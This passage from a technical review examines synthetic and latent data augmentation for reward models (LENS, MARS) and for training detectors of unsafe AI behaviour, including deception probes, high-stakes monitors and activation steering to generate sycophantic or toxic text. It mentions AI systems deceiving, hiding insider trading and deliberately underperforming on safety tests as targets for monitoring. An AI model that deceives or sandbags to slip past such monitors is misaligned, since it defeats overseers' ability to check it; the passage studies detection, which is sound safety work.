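A pretrained generator can supply combinations that the training set lacks. *DDB* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to edit only the part of an image that determines its label. It could turn a cow in a green pasture into a camel in the same pasture, even if the training set showed camels only in deserts. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) points out that methods that only recombine the training images can't produce settings or appearances that those images never show. But pretrained models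 have their own biases, and Qraitem and colleagues note that these models sometimes fail to follow prompts for unusual combinations.

Correcting one spurious correlation does not correct the others. In Ibrahim and colleagues' data, patients with pleural effusion were older on average. One of their methods balanced illness between the sexes but chose each synthetic patient's age to suit the diagnosis, which exaggerated the link with age. On X-rays from a different collection, the gap in AUROC between the best- and worst-served age groups was 0.087 without augmentation. With synthetic patients generated from scratch, the gap was 0.070 for this method and 0.052 to 0.055 for two methods that chose age independently of illness. The same applies to text, where someone would have to specify which link to correct, such as the one between a response's length and its quality or between harm and refusal.

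*SAGE* (2026) tries to avoid the need for such labels. It clusters the training images, uses the clusters as stand-ins for the groups that a spurious correlation creates, and generates images for each cluster. Nobody has to name the misleading feature, but the method still relies on the clusters separating images by that feature. *SAGE* does not treat the clusters as the true groups.

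## What happened when the method was tried on preference data?

LENS, a method by Tao and colleagues, is the main test of latent augmentation on preference data. With 1,000 real pairs, it improved a small reward model more than newly written and labelled text did. But the theory published with it does not explain the gain. The experiments also lack two simple controls, plain copies of the real pairs and new pairings of the real responses. An earlier experiment on text classification shows how much plain copies can achieve.

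### Copies against generated embeddings

A voice assistant sorts each request by intent, such as playing music or checking the weather. When developers add a new intent, they may have only a few example requests. Kumar, Glaude and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look At Feature Space Data Augmentation For Few-Shot Intent Classification*, simulated this by keeping only ten examples of one intent and all examples of the others. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on these requests and used it to turn each request into an embedding of 768 numbers. They then added up to 512 synthetic embeddings for the new intent and trained a single-layer classifier on the real and synthetic embeddings.

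The table gives accuracy across all intents with 512 added embeddings, on two public collections of requests. Each figure averages the results for six or seven choices of new intent, with ten random draws of the ten examples for each choice.

| Method | SNIPS | Facebook Dialog |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 87.46% | 81.29% |
| Plain copies | 95.68% | 89.03% |
| Random noise | 95.65% | 89.02% |
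| VAE | 95.46% | 88.71% |
| Extrapolation | 95.82% | 89.21% |
| Difference between two examples, added to a third | 95.87% | 89.30% |
| Delta-encoder, same intent | 95.88% | 89.15% |
| Delta-encoder, other intents | 95.33% | 87.28% |

Copying the ten real embeddings gained 8.2 points on SNIPS, compared with 8.4 for the best method. The VAE did slightly worse than copying on both collections. Copies add no new information, but they change the balance between classes. The new intent started with ten examples, against roughly 1,900 for each of the others, so the classifier could fit the training data well without predicting it. When Kumar and colleagues kept all the real data, no method raised accuracy on SNIPS by more than 0.12 points.

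The Delta-encoder had worked well on photographs by borrowing variation from other classes. With BERT, borrowing from other intents worked less well than copying examples. Kumar and colleagues concluded that methods from computer vision may not carry over to language. But that conclusion depends on the encoder. With an older type of network in place of BERT, trained on ten copies of each example request, borrowed variation did best, reaching 92.97% on one SNIPS intent, compared with 91.61% for copying.

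Preference data has no rare class to rebalance, since every pair contains one preferred and one rejected response. Any gain a reward model gets from latent augmentation must therefore come from something other than rebalancing. Copies of existing pairs would still be a useful control, because they add as many training steps as synthetic pairs do.

### How LENS makes a synthetic pair

Tao and colleagues first pass each prompt and response through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They keep the last layer's final state, a vector of 4,096 numbers, as the embedding. A thousand preference pairs give 1,000 embeddings $e^+$ of preferred responses and 1,000 embeddings $e^-$ of rejected ones.

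They then train a VAE that compresses each embedding to a code of only 16 numbers. Preferred and rejected responses share most of the encoder and all of the decoder, but each kind has its own final encoder layer, which outputs the mean and spread of the code. The training loss adds a third term to the usual reconstruction and KL terms:

$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L_{\text{VAE}}(e_i^+) + L_{\text{VAE}}(e_i^-) - w \, W_2\big(q_i^+, q_i^-\big) \Big].$$

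Here $q_i^+$ and $q_i^-$ are the Gaussian clouds of codes for the two responses in pair $i$, and $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance between them. For clouds like these, it is

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\|\mu^+ - \mu^-\|^2 + \|\sigma^+ - \sigma^-\|^2}.$$

The minus sign rewards the VAE for moving the two clouds apart. The weight $w$ is 0.1, so this reward is mild.

Tao and colleagues make new examples by adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01 to each code. They generate several noisy codes per response and keep those that are most likely under the VAE, which are the closest to the centre of the cloud. The decoder turns these codes back into vectors of 4,096 numbers.

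The method next pairs every preferred embedding, real or synthetic, with every rejected one for the same prompt. If each response to a prompt has one synthetic version, there are two preferred and two rejected embeddings, which make four pairs. The method then trains a reward model on all the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. This model is a two-layer network that takes an embedding and outputs a score.

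LENS takes little compute because it works with embeddings. Enlarging the data eightfold took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for writing and ranking new responses, and the total running time was 13 times shorter. The VAE has about half a million parameters. Tao and colleagues describe it as 16,000 times smaller than the text generator, but LENS also needs the 8-billion-parameter model to compute the original embeddings.

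One drawback of skipping the text is that nobody can read a synthetic example to check whether its label is right.

### Results with 1,000 real pairs

Tao and colleagues used two public data sets. HH-RLHF contains human judgements about which of two responses is more helpful or harmless, and TL;DR contains judgements about summaries of Reddit posts. They kept 1,000 pairs from each.

They tested every reward model by best-of-16 selection. For each test prompt, the language model wrote 16 responses and the reward model chose the one it scored highest. A gold reward model, a stronger model standing in for human judgement, then scored the chosen response. Their gold model was Skywork, an earlier model from the team behind Skywork-Reward-V2. The table gives the average gold-model score at different augmentation factors $k$, where $k = 1$ means real data only.

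| Method | HH-RLHF, $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | TL;DR, $k=1$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, whole model fine-tuned | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| New text, small network on embeddings | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Noise added to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Samples from a fitted Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
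| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

LENS had the highest score at every augmentation factor on both data sets. Its results are averages over three runs, and the reported variation is at most 0.12, much less than the gain. Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different figures for some results, such as 1.96 instead of 1.94 at $k = 4$, but the differences are too small to matter.

The scores have no natural unit, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. If the gold model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.77 (the gain on HH-RLHF at $k = 8$) corresponds to a 68% chance that the better response wins. In one of the paper's TL;DR examples, a student writes on Reddit that he is too nervous to invite a girl to a film. A clear summary of the post scored 3.4, and a garbled one that calls the two people "M" and "N" scored −0.3. The average gain on TL;DR, 0.70, is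 about a fifth of that gap. Tao and colleagues do not report the score of a randomly chosen response or of the best of the 16, so we can't tell how much of the possible improvement LENS achieved.

The comparison with new text puts LENS at a disadvantage in one respect, because Tao and colleagues labelled the new responses with a reward model trained on the full data set of more than 100,000 pairs. The text methods therefore drew on about a hundred times as many human judgements as LENS did, yet still scored lower. One possible reason is that the researchers built each new pair from the highest- and lowest-ranked responses, which are easy to tell apart and may teach a reward model little.

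Three other text methods did not use an outside reward model. When the language model judged its own responses, the score on HH-RLHF rose from 1.49 to 1.77 at $k = 8$. When the reward model being trained ranked the responses, the score reached 1.63. The third method chose whichever response the language model gave a higher probability, and the score fell to 1.32.

The results for noise and for the fitted Gaussian suggest that the VAE matters. Random noise in 4,096 dimensions mostly points in directions where real embeddings hardly vary, whereas noise in a 16-dimensional code can only move an embedding in ways the decoder has learned. Fitting a Gaussian directly is difficult with so few examples because a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A sample from that Gaussian also doesn't correspond to a response to any particular prompt.

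The noise baseline also provides some evidence about whether training time explains the gain. Tao and colleagues trained the reward model for up to 20 passes through its data. With batches of 128 pairs, the size they used for the VAE, that would be about 160 steps with 1,000 pairs and about 1,250 with 8,000. The real-only model may therefore have stopped before it had learned all it could. But if this explained the gain, adding noise to the embeddings should have helped too, unless the noise was large enough to spoil them, and the paper does not report how large it was.

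LENS also improved the reward model with every other language model tested. At $k = 4$ on HH-RLHF, for instance, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.64 with Gemma-2B and from 1.27 to 2.05 with Qwen-2.5-14B. Adding new text instead raised these scores to 0.55 and 1.74. With Llama and only 100 real pairs, LENS raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, well below the 1.43 achieved with 1,000 real pairs and no augmentation.

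### What the gold reward model can and cannot judge

Tao and colleagues' main results measure agreement with another reward model, the gold model, so a flaw that the two models share would appear as an improvement. The gold model may, for example, favour a style of answer that people do not. Selecting from 16 responses exploits such flaws only to a limited extent. Reinforcement learning optimises much harder for high scores, so it carries a greater risk of over-optimising the reward model.

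One experiment used GPT-4 as the judge instead of Skywork. Tao and colleagues had two reward models choose the best of 16 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, then fine-tuned a language model on each set of choices. GPT-4 preferred the language model trained on the LENS reward model's choices in 61% of comparisons. The other reward model had been trained on new text. Its reported score of 1.62 matches the small network in the table above, not the fully fine-tuned model that scored 1.78, so LENS may not have been compared with the strongest alternative. GPT-4 is also a substitute for human judges, though its flaws probably differ from Skywork's.

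### Which settings produce the gain

Tao and colleagues varied one setting at a time, using 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs and $k = 4$. The standard version scored 1.96, compared with 1.43 for real data alone.

| Change to LENS | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| None | 1.96 |
| Noise variance 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 1.63 |
| Noise variance 1.0 | 1.51 |
| KL weight 0.1 instead of 1 | 1.48 |
| KL weight 5 | 1.23 |
| One encoder for all responses, with no separate final layers | 1.47 |
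| Separate encoders and decoders for preferred and rejected responses | 1.35 |

With a KL weight of 5, augmentation made results worse, so the method needs careful tuning. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing these settings. If the researchers chose them using the same score they report, the results overstate the gain, as happened with SMOTE. The methods that generate new text were tuned less, although Tao and colleagues tried three sampling temperatures and report the best result.

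The paper is inconsistent about the amount of noise. It gives 0.01 as the variance in most places but as the standard deviation in one, which would make the noise ten times smaller. Either way, the noise is small compared with the prior's standard deviation of 1, so a synthetic embedding is close to what the VAE would produce from the original response without noise. Some of the benefit could come from compressing each embedding to 16 numbers, which discards detail that the reward model might otherwise memorise. Adding noise-free reconstructions to the training set, much as DeVries and Taylor did with images, would test this.

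Without the separate final layers, LENS gained only 0.04 over real data alone, which may be the most revealing result. These layers give the encoder information about which response people preferred, so the code can carry the label and the decoder can build it into the synthetic embedding.

One possible explanation is that the VAE learns what preferred responses have in common, so its synthetic pairs emphasise real differences in quality. Another is that it marks preferred and rejected embeddings with artefacts that real ones lack, as image generators can. Fully separate networks would leave such artefacts most easily, and they scored below the real-only baseline. The reward model must have learned something real from the standard version, since best-of-16 selection uses only real responses, but artefacts could still be limiting the gain.

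The term that separates the clouds also works best with a moderate weight. Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.1 improved the score, but weights of 0.5 and 1 made it worse. Tao and colleagues suggest that a large weight makes the synthetic pairs too easy to tell apart, which would fit the explanation above for why the text methods were weak.

### Does the preferred response stay better?

Tao and colleagues' first theorem limits how much of the difference between a preferred response and its rejected partner can disappear when LENS makes a synthetic pair from them. Let $m$ be the margin that the best possible reward model gives the original pair, and $\hat{m}$ its margin for the synthetic pair. In the simplest case, the theorem guarantees with high probability that

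$$\hat{m} \ge m - 2 L_r \,(L_g\, t + \epsilon).$$

$t$ bounds the length of the noise vector, and is about 0.64 for a noise variance of 0.01, 16 dimensions and a probability of 95%. $L_g$ is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch a distance, $L_r$ is the most the reward can change per unit of distance between embeddings, and $\epsilon$ is the VAE's largest reconstruction error.

The guarantee is useful only when the original margin exceeds the possible loss. If that loss is 0.5, a pair with a margin of 2 keeps its order, but one with a margin of 0.3 might not. Tao and colleagues do not report $L_r$ or $L_g$, so the limit on the loss is unknown. Their reported reconstruction error of 0.83 is an average, but the theorem requires the largest error.

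They also checked directly whether the synthetic pairs kept the original preference order, using a reward model trained on 100,000 real pairs. The average margin was 2.86 for the original pairs and 2.64 for the synthetic ones. By this model's scores, 93.9% of the synthetic pairs kept the original order, so about one in 16 had a reversed label. The reversals probably fall mostly on close comparisons, which would be consistent with the theorem.

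Another way to keep labels correct is to make one side of the comparison worse on purpose. *MergeMix* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that answer questions about images. It trained the model to favour an answer more strongly when given the original image than when given a blend of that image and another.

### A threshold that points the wrong way

The second theorem is meant to show that LENS improves the reward model if there are enough real pairs. It uses the trade-off between sampling error and generator bias described earlier. Tao and colleagues assume that the bias shrinks as $N^{-p}$, where $N$ is the number of real pairs. They then divide the error bound with augmentation by the bound without it:

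$$R(k, N) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\, N^{1/2 - p}.$$

A ratio $R$ below 1 favours augmentation. From their experiments, they estimated $p \approx 0.26$, and their other constants give $\rho \approx 0.366$.

As $k$ grows, the ratio approaches $0.366\, N^{0.24}$, which is below 1 only when $N$ is less than about 66. Tao and colleagues reversed the inequality's sign when solving it and concluded that augmentation is guaranteed to help when there are at least 66 real pairs, but with their constants 66 is an upper limit.

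For the main experiment, with 1,000 pairs and $k = 4$, the ratio is

$$R = 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.366 \times 1000^{0.24} \approx 1.94,$$

so synthetic data nearly doubles the bound on the error. With 50 real pairs, augmentation does lower the bound, but only if it enlarges the data set more than 200-fold, and then by at most about 6%.

The corrected result makes intuitive sense because sampling error shrinks as $N^{-0.5}$, while the VAE's error shrinks only as $N^{-0.26}$. Synthetic data therefore becomes less useful relative to real data as the real set grows. Zheng and colleagues found the same obstacle for GANs. Tao and colleagues presented LENS at NeurIPS 2025, and the conference's page for the paper lists no correction.

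A higher bound doesn't prove that the error is higher, and in the experiments LENS helped at every size from 100 to 50,000 real pairs, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

The error in the theorem is the Bradley–Terry loss on real test pairs minus the loss of a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs. Tao and colleagues measured this error for reward models trained with and without synthetic data, and fitted their constants to the results. For 1,000 real pairs, the fitted formulas give an error of about 0.49 without augmentation and 0.81 at $k = 2$. Unless the formulas fit badly at this size, augmentation increased the loss on real pairs even though it improved the choice of responses.

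Both can be true, because best-of-16 selection depends only on which response scores highest. Doubling every score would leave the choices unchanged, but a misranked pair with a margin of −2 would then have a margin of −4, and its loss would rise from 2.13 to 4.02. LENS may produce a reward model that ranks responses better but is overconfident, just as SMOTE can distort predicted probabilities without changing AUROC much. This would matter to anyone who uses the size of the margin, for example to decide which comparisons to send to a human.

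### Comparisons that nobody made

The paper's formula for pairing embeddings draws one from the set of all preferred embeddings and the other from the set of all rejected embeddings. Taken literally, it pairs a preferred response to one prompt with a rejected response to another.

People never made those comparisons between answers to different prompts. Suppose two answers to a hard medical question are both poor, and two answers to a simple arithmetic question are both good. The better medical answer may be worse than the worse arithmetic answer, but a pair built across the two prompts would label it as preferred. In the original data, the Bradley–Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so it does not determine how answers to different prompts should rank.

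Pairing across prompts might still help, because it teaches the reward model what good answers to different prompts have in common. It also doesn't require a VAE, since the 1,000 real pairs alone would yield a million combinations. New pairings of the real responses would therefore be an informative control. If they produced most of the gain, the generator would be unnecessary.

The first theorem suggests the narrower reading, because it compares each synthetic pair with the one real pair it came from. The instructions for the public code, deeplearning-wisc's *VAE Sample Augmentation and Reward Model Training Pipeline (Minimal Reproducible)*, mention a script that generates noisy pairs but do not explain how it matches them.

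The instructions also leave unclear how much data the VAE is trained on, because their example command selects 50,000 samples and sets the training size to 1,000 without specifying which number applies to the VAE. If the VAE were trained on 50,000 labelled pairs, it would bring in outside data, as DAGAN did with other characters, and a reward model trained on 1,000 pairs would no longer be a fair baseline. The example may not match the published experiments, since several of its other settings differ from the paper's. The paper refers to 1,000 seed pairs and gives the VAE's reconstruction error for that number.

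### Rewriting the close comparisons

Another method augments the text itself and concentrates on pairs that the reward model finds difficult. Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, begin each round of training by computing the reward model's margin $m_i$ for every pair. They then divide a fixed budget of paraphrases among the pairs in proportion to

$$e^{-\tau |m_i|},$$

so pairs with margins near zero get the most. A small pretrained language model paraphrases the preferred and rejected responses, and each paraphrase inherits the label of its original. As in LENS, the new versions of a pair's responses combine into several pairs. The reward model trains on the enlarged set, and the next round begins with new margins.

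The argument for this method concerns the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss, which indicates how precisely a pair can pin down the reward model's parameters. The curvature is proportional to

$$c(m) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(m)\,\big(1 - \operatorname{sigmoid}(m)\big).$$

The curvature of the logistic loss is 0.25 at a margin of 0, about 0.10 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that adding enough varied low-margin pairs increases the average curvature in every direction. They also confirmed that pairs with small margins had higher curvature in a sample of 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs.

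Higher curvature means more information only if the pairs are independent and their labels are right. Paraphrases of one comparison all share a single human judgement, so they repeat any mistake in it. People are also more likely to disagree about close comparisons. A paraphrase can also remove whatever made a response better, such as its tone. The proof assumes that all the original pairs have larger margins than the synthetic ones, although the method works by finding original pairs with small margins. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this simplification.

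The formula also uses the absolute value of the margin, so a pair where the reward model scores the wrong response much higher, with a margin of −4, gets no more paraphrases than a pair it ranks correctly with a margin of +4.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs from each of three data sets, with a budget of 2,000 paraphrases per round. They compared MARS with uniform augmentation, which gives every pair the same number of paraphrases, and with West-of-N, which generates new responses and pairs the best with the worst. The reward model trained with MARS ranked the most test pairs correctly on all three data sets. They also used each reward model to train two small language models by reinforcement learning, and had a third language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compare the results.

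| Language model | Preference data | MARS against uniform | MARS against West-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | HH-RLHF | 51:49 | 52:48 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 58:42 | 54:46 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | UltraFeedback | 51:49 | 55:45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HH-RLHF | 52:48 | 62:38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 53:47 | 52:48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | UltraFeedback | 52:48 | 54:46 |

MARS won all twelve comparisons, but most of the margins are small. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split at the 5% level would take about 2,400 judgements, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. The twelve results are also not independent, because the same reward models appear in several of them.

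The narrow lead over uniform augmentation isn't surprising at $\tau = 0.1$, where a pair with a margin of 3 has 74% of the weight of a pair with a margin of 0. If half the pairs had each margin, the uncertain pairs would get about 2.3 paraphrases each and the confident pairs about 1.7. The paper describes confident pairs as getting little or no augmentation, but at this setting only pairs with very large margins would get so little. A higher $\tau$ would test more directly whether it helps to focus augmentation on uncertain pairs.

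West-of-N resembles the text baseline that LENS beat, since both pair the highest-ranked response with the lowest. The LENS and MARS papers therefore both give some reason to doubt that extreme pairs are the best use of synthetic text. But neither paper compares LENS with MARS, and their scores are not comparable because Tao and colleagues trained on embeddings from a model with 8 billion parameters and measured a gold reward, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller text model and measured win rates. The evidence for each method also comes from its own developers.

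## Does synthetic data help where examples of unsafe behaviour are rare?

Synthetic examples can help train a detector of unsafe behaviour when real ones are very scarce. But the benefit levels off quickly, and real examples worked better in the direct comparisons below. In most of this work, a language model generates the examples as text, so the methods are only loosely related to latent augmentation. The closest method is activation steering, which changes a language model's internal activations while it generates text.

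### Probes with one to ten positives

Suppose a developer has three confirmed cases of deception and thousands of ordinary conversations. They could train a probe on three examples of each, or keep all the ordinary conversations as negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared these options on two tasks. The first was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with up to 1,750 legitimate emails as negatives. The second was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with up to 340 honest answers as negatives. For the second task, they used only questions that the model had answered correctly when it was not pressured to lie, so that the probe would detect dishonesty and not ignorance.

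The table shows the effect of keeping all the negatives, averaged over the five best probe designs. Recall is measured at the threshold where 1% of negatives cause false alarms. The last two rows are for the spam probes on text messages, which were not in the training data.

| Test | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
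| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

When there were few positives, the extra negatives clearly helped on the kind of data the probe was trained on. They are real data and very easy to get, so a developer should try them before any generator. The results on text messages were mixed, perhaps because the probe had learned what ordinary emails look like rather than what spam looks like.

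Tyagi and Heimersheim then asked OpenAI's small language model GPT-4o-mini to write new spam emails based on the real ones. One synthetic email per real one worked best for the top five designs. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Adding enough synthetic emails to enlarge the set of positives tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse on average, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Some of the synthetic emails were nearly identical, a mild form of mode collapse, even though the software had rejected exact duplicates.

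Rebalancing doesn't explain this gain for the linear probes. Their training loss already gave the two classes equal total weight, so with three positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counted 583 times as much as each negative. This weighting has the same effect as duplicating the rare examples, which accounted for nearly all of the improvement in Kumar and colleagues' test on voice requests.

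The effect of adding a lot of synthetic data depended on the probe. A probe that compares an activation with the average positive and the average negative performed much worse, because many similar synthetic emails shift the average. Probes built on a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many simpler features, kept improving even with twenty times as many positives.

Spam is an easy case for this method because GPT-4o-mini has presumably seen a great deal of it in training, so it could add outside information to the handful of real emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not try the method on dishonest answers. They warn that if only a misaligned system could produce examples of its own misbehaviour, people could not easily check their quality or variety.

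### Starting from invented conversations

A developer with no real positive examples can have a language model generate the whole training set. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice.

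When McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too heavily on certain words. They therefore had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a classifier that only counts words, and removed the messages it classified most easily. This was meant to break the spurious correlation between wording and stakes in the synthetic data, but it worked only in part. In a shorter account on the forum LessWrong, they report that the finished probe gave a false alarm on a remark about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit.

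The probes reached a mean AUROC of about 0.91 on six outside data sets, including medical records and chatbot conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, this probe would raise 430 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones in a million conversations. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe as a first filter that needs little computation, with a more computationally intensive monitor checking cases where the probe's output is uncertain.

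A few real examples then made a large difference. The original training set had about 8,000 synthetic examples. Adding 32 labelled examples from the data set on which the probe would be used raised mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, closing about a third of the gap to a perfect score. Adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

The synthetic examples were still useful. Probes trained on both synthetic and real examples beat probes trained on the real ones alone, even with 256 real examples, though the advantage shrank as the number of real examples grew.

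GPT-4o wrote the training data and also labelled the test data, so the scores could partly reflect its criteria for high stakes. Human checks reduce this worry, since people agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time and with one another only 77.6% of the time. A bigger limitation for safety is that high stakes are a property of the situation rather than of the model's behaviour. Examples of a model secretly working against its user may be rare and hard to imagine, unlike dangerous medical questions.

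The deception probes mentioned earlier come closer to that problem. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) used two training sets, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other containing responses to simple role-play scenarios. The probes achieved AUROCs of 0.96 and above on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. So staged examples can transfer to quite different situations, although researchers had staged the test situations too.

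### How many kinds of example a probe needs

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how quickly the benefit of synthetic conversations runs out. He trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four language models wrote the training data, and he tested each probe on four to six kinds of conversation.

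He fitted a curve to the AUROC $A(n)$ of a probe trained on $n$ examples:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-s}}.$$

The curve rises from $L$ towards a final level $U$, and $s$ sets its steepness. At $n = m$, the probe has made half its total gain. The table gives median values of $m$ and two measures of how well one kind of conversation substitutes for another.

| | High-stakes situation | Harmful reply | Reply follows instructions |
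|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of test conversation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Examples for half the gain, all kinds mixed | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| Examples for half the gain, matching kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Share of the gain without the matching kind | 95% | 90% | about 67% |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Whichever property the probe detects, it needs only about ten matching examples of each kind of conversation to achieve half the gain. How well the probe transfers to other kinds of conversation depends on the property. A probe that has learned to recognise high-stakes medical conversations does well on other high-stakes conversations, but one that has learned to spot unjustified refusals may miss a reply that contradicts a document the user supplied, even though both are failures to follow instructions.

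Checkervarty gives a rule of thumb for planning. With $K$ kinds and a transfer AUROC of $T$, a mixed set needs about

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a set of the matching kind alone. For high-stakes situations this gives 1.1, and for instructions it gives 3. The measured ratio for instructions was about 5, so the rule is rough, but it shows which properties need more data.

More synthetic data did not make up for a poor match with the test data. Every probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 when trained on real examples that matched the test data, but levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 when trained on synthetic ones. When the prompt gave the generator, Llama-3.3-70B, only a general description of instruction-following, enlarging the training set from 80 to 590 conversations lowered AUROC from 0.78 to 0.71. When the prompt described the six kinds of test conversation, AUROC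 reached 0.88 with 590 conversations.

That description is outside knowledge, and a developer can supply it only for failures that someone has already thought of. If deception, like instruction-following, takes many forms that share little, a thousand examples of one form may do little to reveal another. The study covers only three properties, so it can't establish whether deception has this structure.

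### Steering a model to misbehave

Activation steering generates examples by changing a model's activations rather than its instructions. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues used it in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) to produce four kinds of bad response for training detectors: text unfaithful to a source document, toxic text, hallucinations (false or invented claims) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth).

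They began with 128 pairs for each concept, each containing a real example of the behaviour, $x_i^+$, and a real example without it, $x_i^-$. In the simplest of their four methods, the steering vector is the average difference between the activations $h$ of the two:

$$v = \frac{1}{128} \sum_{i=1}^{128} \big( h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-) \big).$$

A second method rescales this vector to length 1. The third uses the weights of a logistic regression that separates the two groups, and the fourth uses a more flexible classifier called a recursive feature machine. While the model writes, software replaces each current activation $h$ with

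$$h + \lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. This resembles the simple version of the Delta-encoder, which added the difference between two embeddings to a third. Here the rest of the language model acts as the decoder and turns the altered activation into readable text.

Deshpande and colleagues generated text with two versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, at ten steering strengths. Stronger steering generally produced more of the intended behaviour, but made the text less coherent and the responses more alike. They measured variety by how much a compression program could shrink the whole set of responses, since repeated phrases compress well. On this measure, variety fell as steering strength increased for seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, all except sycophancy in the smaller model.

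To test whether the text was useful, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, another language model, as a detector. They replaced all the real positives in its training set with steered ones from the smaller OLMo-2 and kept the real negatives. They made the comparison set by simply instructing OLMo-2 to produce the bad behaviour. The table gives AUROC on real test examples.

| Behaviour | Real positives | Prompted positives | Steered positives, best setting |
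|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

The best steered set beat the prompted set on three of the four behaviours, but real positives beat both on all four. For sycophancy, steering closed only about a fifth of the gap between prompted and real positives.

Most steering settings did worse than prompting, and only 41 of 136 runs beat it. Steering every layer of the model beat prompting in 29 of 112 runs, none of them for toxicity. Steering a single layer, which Deshpande and colleagues tried only for unfaithfulness, beat it in 12 of 24. The table also favours steering because it shows the best test score from many settings. If we choose the setting by validation score instead, steering no longer leads on hallucination (0.988 against 0.989 for prompting),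 but it still leads on sycophancy and unfaithfulness.

The comparison with prompting has other weaknesses. Steering used real examples to find its vector, but the prompts contained none. The prompts also asked for short answers (no more than two sentences for sycophancy and toxicity), while the steered responses were generated without this instruction. A detector could have learned to rely on length, which would fail on real responses. Steering also changed the length of responses, in different directions for the two models.

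Training a detector for every setting is impractical, so Deshpande and colleagues looked for a less demanding way to choose one. They scale the scores for behaviour, coherence and variety to lie between 0 and 1, then take the harmonic mean, as F1 does with precision and recall. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a harmonic mean of 0.23. This measure was positively correlated with the detector's AUROC for all four behaviours, but the correlation never exceeded 0.49. The strength of the intended behaviour was a bad guide on its own because it was negatively correlated with AUROC for all four.

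The experiment also doesn't test augmentation when real examples are scarce. Finding and tuning each vector took 228 real positives, many more than the one to ten that Tyagi and Heimersheim had in mind. And the steered examples replaced real ones instead of being added to them. Deshpande and colleagues explain that when they added synthetic positives to the full real set, good and bad settings gave nearly the same AUROC, so they could not tell the settings apart. They don't report a gain over real data alone.

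### When the model refuses every harmful example

A detector can also fail because its training data lack a combination of features. Developers want a monitor that recognises a harmful request even when the model would answer it. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) examined Latent Guard, a monitor designed for this purpose, on 15 open language models.

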